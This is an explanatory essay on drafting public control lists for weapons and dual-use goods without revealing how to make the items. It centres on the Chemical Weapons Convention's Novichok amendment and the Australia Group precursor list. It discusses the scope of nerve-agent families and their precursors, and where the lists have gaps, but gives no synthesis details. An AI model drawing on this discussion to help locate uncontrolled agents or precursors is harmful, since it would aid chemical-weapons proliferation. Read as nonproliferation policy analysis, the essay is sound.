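# How to Write Public Control Lists for Dangerous Items Without Giving the Recipe

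## What a control-list entry has to do, and how it can give too much away

A control list sets out items whose export, production or possession the law restricts, or which holders must declare to a government. These lists cover weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each numbered item, called an entry, is a short technical description, usually with notes and exemptions. A company reads the entry to find out whether it needs a licence, a licensing officer checks the company's application against it, and a customs officer checks the shipment against it. Anyone else can read it too, including people who want to build the item. Drafters of chemical, biological and nuclear lists have dealt with this problem for decades, and governments that want to restrict AI systems based on their capabilities now face it too.

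The purpose of listing an item is to make exporters ask permission before they ship it, and a listing is seldom a ban. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014), a study of how governments amend the lists, divides an export control system into three parts: the list, which defines the items; licensing, in which officials decide who may receive them; and compliance work, which catches exporters who never applied. Evans expects officials to approve most applications.

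### The four list systems

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, has an Annex on Chemicals containing three lists called schedules. The member states negotiated the schedules, and each must apply them to the companies and laboratories on its territory. Listing a chemical brings it under the treaty's verification rules, which cover declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and inspections by its staff. According to *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), an OPCW guide for diplomats, the schedules do not define chemical weapons, so an unlisted poison can still be an illegal weapon.

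The Australia Group is an informal arrangement, without its own treaty, in which 42 countries and the European Union agree on common lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment that could help a chemical or biological weapons programme. Each participant writes the lists into its own export law and decides its own licence applications. Exporters need a licence for listed items. According to the Australia Group's *Activities* page, all participants require licences for the export of 89 precursors (chemicals used to make other chemicals).

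The Nuclear Suppliers Group does similar work for nuclear exports, through guidelines that supplier governments apply in national law. It keeps two lists. The Trigger List covers nuclear materials and equipment made for nuclear use, which may be exported only if the recipient country accepts international safeguards. These safeguards are inspections and accounting that check whether material has gone into weapons. Items on the Dual-Use List need an export licence.

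The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began operations in 1996, covers conventional weapons and related dual-use goods. Its members choose the listed items by consensus. According to a World Trade Organization (WTO) profile, it has 42 members and their decisions are politically binding, so the legal force comes from each country's own export controls. Members must also tell one another when they transfer, or refuse to transfer, certain listed goods.

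Participating countries copy the agreed texts almost word for word, as Evans notes, and they may add items but not remove them. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), for example, merges entries from all four systems, and from a fifth for missiles, into one document, with a code letter in the margin showing where each borrowed entry came from. Some entries, including one on quantum computers, have no code because Britain added them from outside the international regimes.

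### The parts of an entry

Entry 4A001.a.1 of the British list covers certain rugged computers and is harmless enough to take apart in full.

The identifier is 4A001.a.1. The 4 stands for computers and the A for complete systems, equipment and components, rather than test gear, materials, software or know-how. A W in the margin shows that the text came from Wassenaar. A second code, with an asterisk, refers to the missile regime and means that the reader should consult the source text there. The description covers "electronic computers and related equipment", together with their assemblies and components. The threshold is based on temperature, and the entry applies to machines specially designed to be rated for operation below −45 °C or above 85 °C.

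The entry also contains a note that refers readers to 4A101, which covers ruggedised computers for rockets, and an exemption for computers specially designed for civil cars, trains or aircraft. A control unit beside a hot car engine may well meet the threshold but is exempt. A company that stops reading at the threshold will apply for licences it does not need.

Chemical lists also identify substances by the registry number that the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns to each one. A customs officer can match these numbers without knowing any chemistry. They are only an aid, however, because the wording of the entry determines what is covered. The OPCW's scientific advisers warned against relying on the numbers alone to decide what the schedules cover.

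Some notes do much heavier work than a signpost. Entry 4A003.b covers digital computers whose "adjusted peak performance" exceeds 70 weighted teraflops, a unit equal to a trillion adjusted calculations per second. Nobody could apply that threshold without a method of measurement, so a technical note supplies one:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is the peak rate at which one processor adds or multiplies numbers of 64 bits or more, and W is a weight, 0.9 for vector processors (which work on whole rows of numbers at once) and 0.3 for all others. A made-up machine with 1,000 ordinary processors, each capable of 0.2 trillion calculations per second, scores 0.3 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 60 and stays off the list. With vector processors of the same speed, it scores 180 and needs a licence. To prevent a likely dispute, the note defines the rate as the theoretical maximum and counts operations as simultaneous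 if the maker claims in a brochure that they are. An official can calculate the score from the paperwork, but the formula tells a reader nothing useful about how to build such a computer.

### Why governments publish the lists

On 25 September 2005, security staff in Vienna ordered Gottfried Heinrich off an aeroplane because he had tennis racquets in his cabin bag. European rules prohibited certain articles on board, but the annex with the latest measures had never appeared in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Heinrich sued. *A list of articles prohibited on board aeroplanes cannot be enforced* (2009), the European Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, reports that the annex had no binding force in so far as it sought to impose obligations on individuals. The judges declined to say whether the annex had changed the list of prohibited articles, because it had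 not been published.

The reasoning in the European Court of Justice's *Gottfried Heinrich* (2009) rests on legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know precisely what the rules demand of them and act accordingly. According to the court's summary before the ruling, its Advocate General, Eleanor Sharpston, had also objected that if annexes could stay unpublished, lawmakers could escape the duty to publish by moving the substance of any law into one. The aviation rules did reserve some matters for officials, such as acceptance tests for equipment, but the list of prohibited articles was not among them. Although the case concerns EU law and hand luggage, its logic carries over easily to export controls, where the duties also sit in annexes and a company that guesses wrong faces penalties.

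Countries outside a group also need the text, because many of them borrow it. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page offers the list of military goods as a separate document to help non-members draw up their own lists. If the list were secret, only members could apply it, and a buyer could turn to a supplier in a nearby country outside the group.

The Australia Group (2026) went further in the chair's statement at the end of its Paris plenary on 12 June 2026, arguing that open publication of its lists strengthens norms against the development and use of chemical and biological weapons. The statement does not explain how. Presumably a public list serves as a detailed joint declaration of which trade 42 countries regard as sensitive, so a supplier elsewhere can no longer plead ignorance. That is plausible, but the Group publishes the lists itself, and the statement gives no evidence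 that they affect anyone's behaviour.

It is easier to check whether countries outside the group borrow its lists. The same statement reports that many do, and that Albania and Montenegro formally declared their adherence in 2025, the first to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015. Formal adherence is therefore rare, but a country can copy a public list without declaring anything. The WTO's *Australia Group*, a profile the group prepared itself, also says the openness of the lists helps make the arrangement effective.

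### What a published entry can give away

The usual terms for describing the risks of publication come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Four of the types he lists are relevant to control lists.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a suitably prepared developer even without the details. Sometimes just demonstrating that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed at it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea, even one already in print. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm and an adversary has to find the effective ones, so anyone who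 singles out a few of them makes the search easier. A template hazard comes from presenting a model that others can imitate. Bostrom has in mind things like a firm's processes or organisation, which a competitor can copy without reading any secret document.

Control lists seem to be a clear source of attention hazard. Specialists from dozens of governments decide which items are worrying enough to list, then publish the result, and some lists also rank the items. The criteria for the first chemical schedule include whether a chemical has a history as a weapon and whether it has any real peaceful use, so a place on that schedule reflects a graded expert judgement. Wassenaar marks some of its dual-use items as sensitive and a few as very sensitive, and the British list reprints the marks. For example, the line on computers hardened against radiation has a mark, while the line before it, on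 computers that survive extreme temperatures, does not. However, the lists are long and include many goods with large civilian markets, so they single out the most worrying items less precisely than a short list would.

The template hazard is less obvious, and Bostrom does not discuss lists under it. A list would come closest to it if the entries followed the order in which a weapons programme needs the items. Even if each entry were bland, the sequence would show how to organise the work. The British dual-use list mostly avoids this by sorting goods by branch of technology (electronics, lasers, marine equipment) rather than by the weapon they might serve.

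Bostrom argues that secrecy has an information hazard of its own, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. He says he is cataloguing harms without trying to establish how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of openness. A drafter can use his catalogue as a list of things to look for, but needs other evidence to decide how much weight to give each one.

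An entry can reveal information at three levels: that an item exists, what it does, and how to make it. The rugged-computer entry reveals the first two, that such computers exist and that they run below −45 °C or above 85 °C. It doesn't describe the chips, casing or cooling that make this possible. Every entry has to reveal the first level, and most need some of the second, because performance often separates the sensitive version of a product from the ordinary one.

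Entries can start to give too much away at the third level. Evans warns that a very specific description "could be essentially a blueprint for the item", which a public list would make available to anyone. He gives no example of an entry that went so far. Some British entries on chip-making equipment go partway, naming the material a machine deposits, the class of chemical that supplies it and a temperature range for the process. But the range is wide, and a competent manufacturer would still have to work out nearly everything else. Entry 3E505 on the same list controls recipes without disclosing any. It restricts know-how for making a certain type of advanced transistor, including "process recipes", and a note defines a process recipe as the conditions and parameters for a particular process step. Exporters learn that recipes need a licence and what counts as a recipe.

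The three levels do not correspond neatly to harm, because the same sentence can be safe for one audience and reveal too much to another. Bostrom's point about the prepared developer means that the second level, or even the first, can be enough for a reader who already has the skills. Evans reaches a similar view on practical grounds. He sees a case for broad wording when the skills and resources to make an item are readily available in places that worry the state.

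### Four questions for any entry

1. Can a regulated party tell whether the entry covers its item?
2. Would two inspectors reach the same answer?
3. What does a hostile reader gain that was not already public?
4. Will the entry still fit after small changes to the item?

Publishing a list does not ensure that readers can tell whether an item is on it. The European aviation rules did have a published list, which prohibited bludgeons and gave "baseball clubs or similar instruments" among its examples. Heinrich could have read all of it and still not known whether tennis racquets were banned. The selection criteria reprinted by the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) therefore include whether drafters can specify an item clearly and objectively. But precise entries can also be hard to apply. The EU list describes infrared cameras by detector type, material and wavelength rather than by name, so a firm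 that sells them has to work out whether its product matches. Evans reports that supporters of detailed lists think exporters find them easier to apply, but he also observes that detail makes a list harder to understand and gives companies more room to argue that their product falls outside it. Whether detail helps a firm may depend on whether it has good engineers.

Whether inspectors agree depends on the kind of fact an entry asks them to judge. They can read a computer's temperature rating on its data sheet, but two honest officials can disagree about whether it was "specially designed" for that rating or for civil cars, because the answer depends on somebody's intentions. Language adds to the problem. Evans mentions that the entry for unmanned aerial vehicles also covered model aircraft when translated into Russian, so Wassenaar added a note to exclude them. An entry on parachutes used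 both "rangers", an American term, and "paratroopers", a British one, until a 2009 redraft replaced both with "parachutists".

How much an entry helps hostile readers depends on what they could already find elsewhere. If any textbook has the same facts, the entry adds little information, but it may still draw attention to them, so prior publication doesn't fully settle the question. Official commentary matters as much as the entry. Evans found in 2014 that the nuclear, chemical-biological and missile groups all had handbooks to help match goods to entries, but only the missile handbook was public. The Australia Group's *Control List Handbooks* page now presents a two-volume handbook for officials on the group's website, so the missile handbook may no longer be the only public one. Evans speculated that states might value some ambiguity in the public text because sharper definitions could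 help proliferators.

Makers most often escape an entry through small changes. A company can avoid 4A001.a.1 by rating its computer to 84 °C, perhaps without altering the hardware. Listing products by brand would be even worse because, as Evans points out, a company could escape by renaming them. The British entry on quantum computers guards against small changes by setting eight bands instead of a single threshold. The bands tolerate a higher error rate as the number of qubits (the machine's basic units) rises: at most 1 error in 10,000 operations for machines with 34 to 99 qubits, at most 1 in 1,000 for those with 100 to 199, and so on up to 2,000 qubits, where the error rate no longer matters. A builder therefore cannot get off the list merely by trading a few qubits for much better ones. Gaps remain at the edges of the bands, and a 99-qubit machine with 5 errors in 10,000 operations still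 falls outside the entry.

Broad wording closes such gaps more simply. "Electronic equipment specially designed for military use" still applies however often the equipment is redesigned, and a weapon-builder learns almost nothing from it. But exporters and inspectors are left to argue over what the designer intended. Evans adds that neither style saves on staff, because officials must keep revising a detailed list, while a broad one requires more officials to interpret it at the licensing desk.

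## Naming chemicals by family: the Chemical Weapons Convention schedules

Some entries in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention cover more substances than anyone could list. For these entries, the drafters describe a molecule with blanks in it and state what may fill each blank. A chemist who knows the structure of a substance can then tell whether an entry covers it, without having to argue about a designer's intentions.

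### Single chemicals, families and examples

The simplest entries name one substance. Schedule 1, for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, lists the natural poisons ricin and saxitoxin this way. Schedule 3, for chemicals that industry may produce in bulk, lists phosgene and hydrogen cyanide the same way. The sulfur mustards share one entry in Schedule 1, which names nine of them individually. Anyone can apply entries like these, but they cover only the chemicals they name, so a tenth sulfur mustard would be off the list.

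A family entry gives a chemical structure with variable parts and covers every chemical that fits it. The variable parts are usually alkyl groups, which are carbon and hydrogen atoms arranged in chains, branches or rings. The OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), an annotated edition of the schedules for readers without a chemistry background, marks each variable part with a numbered letter R and lists beside it the groups it can stand for.

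Entry 11 of Schedule 2 covers a family of amino alcohols small enough to count by hand. Each chemical in the family has two positions that can each hold any of four small alkyl groups. Under a rule at the head of the schedules, every combination counts as listed unless the entry exempts it. Since the two positions are interchangeable, there are 10 combinations rather than 16: four with the same group twice and six with two different groups. The entry exempts two of the 10, presumably because industry uses them widely, which leaves eight chemicals and their salts.

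Other families have no upper limit. Entry 4 of Schedule 2 specifies one feature around a phosphorus atom and lets nearly everything else in the molecule vary. The entry is so broad that the drafters had to exempt an insecticide, fonofos, by name.

Most family entries also give examples, introduced by "e.g.". Sarin, probably the best-known nerve agent, has no entry of its own in Schedule 1 and appears only as an example of a family. The examples help readers picture the family but do not limit it. A drafter can therefore name a famous member, an obscure one or none without changing which chemicals the entry covers.

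### Why registry numbers cannot define an entry

The OPCW's scientific advisers warn against relying on registry numbers alone because the numbers and the chemicals do not correspond one to one. Many members of a family have no number, often because nobody has reported making them, while other chemicals have several. A version of a chemical with heavier isotopes of some atoms, or with the same atoms in a different spatial arrangement (a stereoisomer), may have its own number. The advisers recommend treating all such versions as part of the parent chemical's entry, whatever their numbers. They also see no scientific reason to treat a chemical and its protonated salt differently. Each of these variants could fall outside the list if only the printed numbers counted.

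Registry numbers can also be misprinted. The annotated edition gives the same number for an exempt chemical in entry 11 of Schedule 2 and an example of a controlled chemical in entry 12, evidently by mistake. The names and drawings make clear which chemical is which, but an officer who checked only the number could clear the wrong shipment.

Relying on structure instead of numbers makes the schedules harder for non-chemists to use. Kelle's 2022 study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, observes that comparing a molecule with a family description may be straightforward for a chemist but is likely to be impractical for many of the officials who enforce the treaty. Software could make the comparison for them, but somebody would have to build tools that non-chemists can use routinely, and the member states would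 have to agree on how to test and accept them. Until then, an officer who can't find a chemical's number in the schedules still won't know whether the chemical is controlled.

### Two drafts for the same nerve agents

Between 2018 and 2020, governments wrote two competing entries for Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The two entries allow an unusually direct comparison of drafting methods. According to Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, Western governments knew of Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the treaty, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and feared that publicising a new class of nerve agents would help others acquire it. The schedules that governments signed in 1993 therefore left Novichoks out.

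Despite this silence, a former Soviet weapons chemist later published structures in a book, and other authors published different ones. Kelle found that these publications contradicted one another and that nobody could independently verify which structures, if any, belonged to the real agents.

In March 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. In June a discarded perfume bottle containing the same chemical poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, one of whom, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. The OPCW's director-general asked its scientific advisers to review what was known about new types of nerve agent. They found no commercial source or use for any of the chemical families they examined. They also urged governments to share what they knew while keeping the risk of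 proliferation low.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint draft on 16 October 2018 that added two families to Schedule 1, each with four blanks. Every blank could hold an alkyl group of up to ten carbon atoms, including rings, and two of the four could hold a hydrogen atom instead. The sponsors gave one example for each family and noted that neither had a known registry number. Kelle reports that nobody had previously associated either example with Novichoks in the open or scientific literature.

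Russia submitted its own draft on 30 November, with five items. The first two used the same basic structures as the joint draft but allowed far fewer variations, so in their final form they covered only seven chemicals. The third was a single structure outside the joint draft's families. The fourth covered carbamates, an unrelated class that the United States had researched as warfare agents but never turned into weapons. The fifth was a group that some publications had offered as alternative structures for Novichoks. According to a conference report by CBW Events, both drafts covered the Salisbury chemical.

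The OPCW did not publish the Russian draft. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, the US Commerce Department disclosed the draft's contents in August 2019, when it asked the public whether the proposed additions would affect legitimate business. A government can hardly ask companies about an entry without showing them what it covers, so consultation can disclose a draft long before anyone adopts it.

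### Whether the sponsors chose uninformative examples on purpose

The examples in the joint draft lie at the edge of their families. According to Kelle, three of the four blanks contain straight chains of ten carbon atoms, the longest the entry permits, and the fourth is effectively at its limit too. A cautious drafter would choose such examples because readers learn almost nothing from them beyond the definition.

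This was plausibly a deliberate choice. Western governments had stayed silent about these agents in the 1990s partly to avoid publicising them. Kelle adds that participants often raised proliferation concerns when discussing the advisers' report and the proposed changes.

But a drafter may also choose an example at the limit simply to show where the limit is. Or the sponsors may have wanted to hide how much their intelligence services knew about particular agents, which would lead to the same examples. Neither Kelle nor Costanzi and Koblentz report a sponsor explaining the choice.

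*Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* (Shulgin, 2019), a speech by Russia's ambassador to the OPCW's Executive Council, described the examples as "abstract chemicals" that might not exist or be toxic. Shulgin said Russia had asked which scientific literature described the second example as a known toxic chemical, and whether the sponsors had studied it themselves, but had received no clear answers. Sponsors protecting sensitive information would have kept quiet, but so might diplomats who didn't want to help an opponent criticize their draft. It is therefore reasonable to guess that the choice was deliberate, but this is only a guess.

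Shulgin's speech also disclosed the molecular mass of the chemical found in Salisbury, which the joint draft had not. He compared the second example with that chemical to show how heavy the second example was. The OPCW then circulated the speech as an official document. Sponsors who word an entry carefully still cannot control what other governments put on the record while arguing about it.

### The case against broad families

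Shulgin's main technical objection was that the joint families were too broad. The second example has a molecular mass of 657 grams per mole, compared with 267 for the nerve agent VX, and he doubted that such a large molecule would be poisonous. Schedule 1 is for the most dangerous chemicals, and its criteria include whether a chemical is lethal or incapacitating enough to serve as a weapon. On this view, the joint draft put chemicals on the strictest list without evidence that they belonged there.

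However, a chemical can also qualify for the schedule if its structure is closely related to that of a listed one and it "can be expected to have comparable properties". This supports listing most families, but the argument is weaker for the least similar members, whose properties may well differ. Even for more similar members, the evidence was uncertain. Costanzi and Koblentz mention computer studies whose results conflict with the very high toxicity the former Soviet chemist had reported. The director-general's evaluation nevertheless found no obstacle to listing the two joint families, and Kelle sees their breadth as a way to cover every potentially toxic relative.

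Another problem with Shulgin's objection is that the lists are public. If the drafters had cut each family back to the members known to be highly toxic, as the argument implies, the entries would have been more accurate, but they would also have shown weapon-builders which members those were. A broad family makes the dangerous chemicals harder to pick out because it includes harmless ones too.

Whether this justifies the extra breadth depends on who else uses the chemicals. For the joint families, the burden was probably small because the advisers had found no commercial uses. It would be much greater for a family with many useful chemicals, because companies would have to declare or license them all, or persuade governments to write exemptions. Entry 11 of Schedule 2 already needed two exemptions in a family of ten.

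An older entry shows the benefit of drafting broadly. Kelle points out that entry 4 of Schedule 2, the unlimited family with the exempt insecticide, already covered some of the structures in the two new drafts. It had therefore controlled some Novichoks since 1997, without naming them and before Schedule 1 listed any, though Schedule 2's controls are lighter.

Shulgin also complained that the joint draft would control only "two abstract representatives" of the families. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the two compounds were examples and the family descriptions set the scope. But the mistake is easy to make, because a reader who can't follow the chemical description will naturally look at the example, and an unfamiliar example makes the entry seem narrower or stranger than it is.

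### Counting the structures

Kelle calculates how many chemicals one of the joint families covers. Leaving rings aside, there are 879 different alkyl groups with one to ten carbon atoms. Two of the blanks can hold any of these or a hydrogen atom, which makes 880 choices for each. The other two blanks cannot hold hydrogen and are interchangeable, so they allow 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 different pairs. Multiplying these together gives

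880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10¹¹

or about 300 billion structures. The second family has the same blanks and therefore the same number again. Once rings and unrestricted salts come in, there is no theoretical limit. The two matching items in the Russian draft covered six structures in one family and one in the other, seven in all.

We can measure the gap in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one particular structure from 3 × 10¹¹ with no other information takes log₂(3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 38 bits, while picking one from seven takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. (Counting both joint families adds one bit to the first figure.) By this measure, a reader of the Russian draft needs about 35 fewer questions.

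This calculation greatly overstates the protection that the joint draft offered, because it treats all 300 billion structures as equally likely. A trained chemist would rule out most of the family on general principles and start with the structures already in print. Suppose, for illustration, that this left 100 serious candidates. Choosing among them takes about 6.6 bits, so the advantage of the Russian draft would shrink from 35 bits to less than 4. The broad wording may still slow an amateur, but it does much less to hinder the people most able to use the answer.

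The count also leaves out the value of confirmation. Before 2018 a reader could find several conflicting accounts of what a Novichok was, with no way to choose between them. The joint draft gave official backing to one kind of structure, especially once diplomats supporting it had said publicly that its families covered Novichoks, including the chemical used in Salisbury. The Russian draft went further and gave that backing to particular compounds. However, neither draft described how to make anything, and identifying a chemical's structure is only the first step in producing it.

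### What the final text gave away

The joint draft reached the schedules only after a year of bargaining. The OPCW's *Recommendation for a Change to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the Executive Council endorsed it on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus but did not block it. On 25 February the Council rejected the Russian package. The OPCW's staff had concluded that its fifth item did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and Nicola Stewart told the meeting that British authorities had reached very similar conclusions about the Russian draft (*Statement by Nicola Stewart*, 2019). The European Union (2019) wanted the other four items added in a way consistent with the joint draft.

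In April Russia objected to the first result and Burundi to the second, so both drafts went to the annual conference of all member states. Russia proposed merging them, but the joint sponsors insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped its fifth item. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both texts together by consensus.

The OPCW's staff then had to combine them. Russia's first two items fell entirely within the joint families, so the staff kept the broad descriptions as entries 13 and 14 and dropped the narrower ones. They kept the Russian examples, which appear directly below those from the joint draft in the consolidated text, reprinted in the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). Russia's single structure became entry 15 and the carbamates entry 16.

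As a result, the official list covers as much as the broad draft and reveals much of what the narrow one did. If the joint sponsors had meant to keep specific agents out of the text, the compromise defeated that purpose. A drafter can choose examples that reveal little, but in a treaty that works by consensus, other governments can add more informative ones.

The examples also received registry numbers. Shulgin had complained that the OPCW was arranging numbers for chemicals that did not exist, whereas the numbers already in the schedules belonged to real ones. The guidance prints a number for every example in the new entries, which helps customs officers but also gives everyone else a precise search term.

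The name of the first family needed two corrections. The Council's recommendation misspelt a word in it. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the decision that the conference adopted, fixed the spelling but kept another chemical term that did not match the one in the family's own example, and the consolidated text replaced that term. The wording of a family entry decides which chemicals the law covers, so a small error there matters more than one in the name of a single substance listed with its registry number.

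The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, the date Costanzi and Koblentz also give. Under the treaty, they entered into force for all members 180 days after the director-general notified them on 10 December 2019. Kelle's date of 20 June appears to be an error. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date for Canada, which is hard to reconcile with a single date for all members. From 7 June 2020, governments had to declare facilities working with the new chemicals above the treaty's thresholds and notify the OPCW of transfers between countries.

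### The missing name and the growth in research

The word "Novichok" does not appear in the new entries. Kelle found that OPCW publications generally avoided it before the amendment, and that the organisation's later technical documents do not identify the listed chemicals as Novichoks either. The conference's decision on the joint draft refers instead to an unscheduled toxic chemical.

Leaving out the name can't have concealed much. The same decision mentions the incident in Salisbury and the loss of life after a second exposure in Amesbury, so a reader could easily find the name in news reports. Supporters of the joint draft used it in their speeches, as did Shulgin. Another reason for the omission may have been that the name had no agreed scientific meaning. Different writers had attached it to different structures, so using it in a legal text would have invited disputes about which chemicals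 the text covered.

Open research on the agents has grown. Kelle notes that since the advisers reported in July 2018, authors have published guidance for emergency crews, reviews of the older literature, computer studies, and laboratory work on detection and decontamination. This growth might look like an example of the attention hazard, in which an official list draws scientists to a dangerous subject.

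The timing makes that difficult to show. July 2018 was three months before anyone submitted a draft, and some of the publications Kelle cites appeared before the conference adopted anything. The Salisbury poisonings had already made the agents world news and given doctors, police forces and defence laboratories an urgent reason to study them. Because the growth followed both an attack and an amendment, we cannot tell from it how much the amendment contributed.

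The listing was also meant to encourage some of this research. Laboratories need reference data to recognise a chemical in a sample, and the OPCW has since added validated data on several of the new chemicals to its database. Papers on detection and treatment help defenders, although some of their contents may also help others.

The carbamates in entry 16 would be a better test. They joined Schedule 1 on the same day as the Novichoks, but no recent poisoning had drawn attention to them. If research on them also rose sharply after 2020, the listing would be a more likely cause, but Kelle does not make that comparison.

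### The agent used on Navalny

In August 2020, two months after the new Schedule 1 entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Germany asked the OPCW for help, and laboratory analysis identified a chemical that was not on any schedule but combined features of several of the newly listed ones. The treaty still banned its use as a weapon, as it does for any toxic chemical, but the declaration and inspection rules for scheduled chemicals did not apply.

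Costanzi and Koblentz had warned of such gaps that April. Entry 15 names a single structure, as the Russian draft had, and they argued that this left close relatives outside the schedule. They recommended widening the entry into a family, like entries 13 and 14, and adding another family that neither draft had included. The Navalny case fits their warning, since the agent closely resembled listed chemicals but was not listed itself.

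However, their recommendation also creates an information hazard. Critics who argue that a public list has a gap usually have to say where it is, and governments take a long time to close it. Governments adopted the Novichok amendment 20 months after the Salisbury attack, and it took effect six months later. In the meantime, a hostile reader can use the proposed addition to learn what the schedule doesn't yet cover. Defining a family broadly from the start leaves fewer gaps to point out.

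Kelle concludes from the case that no list will ever be complete, however long or sophisticated. This is also true of lists with family entries. A family entry can cover relatives of a known agent that nobody has made yet, but only if those relatives share the structure the drafters described.

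## Naming ingredients and organisms: the Australia Group lists

The Australia Group's list of chemical weapons precursors names every chemical individually, with no entries for families of chemicals. The latest version, *Export Control List* (2025), has 91 entries, two more than the number on the Group's *Activities* page. Each entry is a single line. Entry 44, for instance, covers sodium fluoride, which is also an ingredient of toothpaste. It consists of the name, the registry number 7681-49-4 and the words "Not Listed", meaning the chemical is not on any schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The entry does not include a reason for the control.

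The list began in 1989 as a "warning list" of 50 chemicals, according to *Australia Group (AG)*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI. At first the Group only suggested that members control these chemicals, but members later agreed to control all 50. A technical note now extends each entry to hydrates, isotopic versions and stereoisomers of the chemical, whatever their registry numbers. Some salts have their own entries, so four chemicals appear twice, once alone and once as a hydrochloride.

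### What the list leaves out

The first 65 entries follow no obvious order, and no heading groups the chemicals by the weapon they could help make. Grouping them that way would have given readers a list of ingredients for each agent.

The lines still contain a few clues. The last column gives the treaty schedule for 40 of the chemicals, nearly half the list, so a reader can see how governments have graded them. Three are on Schedule 1, the strictest. The column reads "Not Listed" for another 25 chemicals and is blank for the 26 that the Group has added since 2020, so a reader can also tell which entries are new.

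Another website supplies links between chemicals and agents that the official list omits. Costanzi Research's *Australia Group Chemical Weapons Precursors List*, a free annotated copy, shows each chemical's structure and its place on other control lists, and its introduction explains which agents most of the recent additions relate to. Readers can download the table as a spreadsheet.

The first volume of the United States Government's *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook* has photographs of goods as an inspector might find them, such as a chemical in a tote bin. *Expanding the Australia Group's Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2023) cites the handbook for the commercial uses of some chemicals. This information helps customs officers, but it also helps a hostile reader infer that if a listed chemical has almost no commercial use, governments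 probably listed it only because of a weapon.

*The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes the handbook as unofficial. Australia's regulator, Defence Export Controls, still referred exporters to it in *DSGL Webinar Response to questions* (2026) when asked where to find help with ambiguous wording. Even if drafters keep an entry brief, the commentary on it may be more detailed.

A trained chemist may not need the table or the handbook, because a systematic chemical name describes a structure, and the structure often suggests what the chemical could be made into. So the omission mostly hides the link from people without chemical training, who could do little with it anyway.

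Leaving out the link between the listed names also makes the list less useful to honest companies, because a sales clerk who sees 91 unconnected names is unlikely to notice that several orders from one customer belong together. Officials can partly make up for this in private, since Brockmann reports that participants share trends in illicit purchasing at confidential meetings. There may still be a good reason to keep the link out of the public text, because including it would officially confirm something that readers must otherwise work out or take from an academic's website.

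### The additions of February 2020

The date of an addition can reveal its purpose, even without a table. At its 2019 plenary, the Australia Group put the "possible listing of Novichoks precursors" on the agenda for its next meeting. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted the Novichok amendment that November. The Group met in Bratislava on 5 and 6 February 2020 and then used a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a participant objects by a set date, in this case 28 February. That same day, the Australia Group (2020) announced the additions and called them Novichok precursors in the headline.

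The Group added 24 chemicals, although some accounts give the number as 22. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security printed all 24 with their registry numbers in *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020), and they fill 24 consecutive lines of the current list. Costanzi Research's *Australia Group Update* gives the same figure. Accounts with the lower number also put the whole list at 87 chemicals, but the Group's own page gives 89, which matches the 65 chemicals listed before plus the 24 additions.

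The announcement stated the purpose of the batch. Even if it hadn't, anyone who compared the old and new lists could have guessed the purpose from 24 new names in a row, added three months after a treaty amendment about one group of weapons. The timing reveals less than the annotated table, because it links the batch as a whole to Novichoks, while the table divides the batch by agent. The timing also doesn't help identify the relevant chemicals that, as Costanzi Research notes, were already on the list.

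The American rule shows how hard it is to hide which chemicals were added together. The Bureau sorted its list alphabetically, which scattered the new chemicals among the old ones. But exporters need to know what has changed, so the same rule includes a table that marks each addition as previously "Not listed". The sorting also changed the numbers of older entries. Hydrogen fluoride moved from tenth place to fourteenth, and the Bureau had to correct the old number in the special export authorisations of two chip makers in China. The Australia Group instead adds new chemicals at the end of its list, which keeps old references valid but shows the order in which the chemicals were added.

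Another way to weaken the inference would be to wait, or to save up unrelated additions and publish them together. But delay leaves the chemicals uncontrolled, and governments are already slow to act. The Group added dipropylamine in November 2023, according to Costanzi Research. American controls on it took effect on 23 December 2024, according to *Export Controls on Chemicals and Biological Agents Updated*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) had combined the decisions of four Group meetings into one rule. So for 13 months the public list included a chemical of concern that the American list did not yet cover. The United States had implemented the 2020 batch in less than four months. Catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted goods suspected of being meant for weapons, may have filled some of the gap for dipropylamine.

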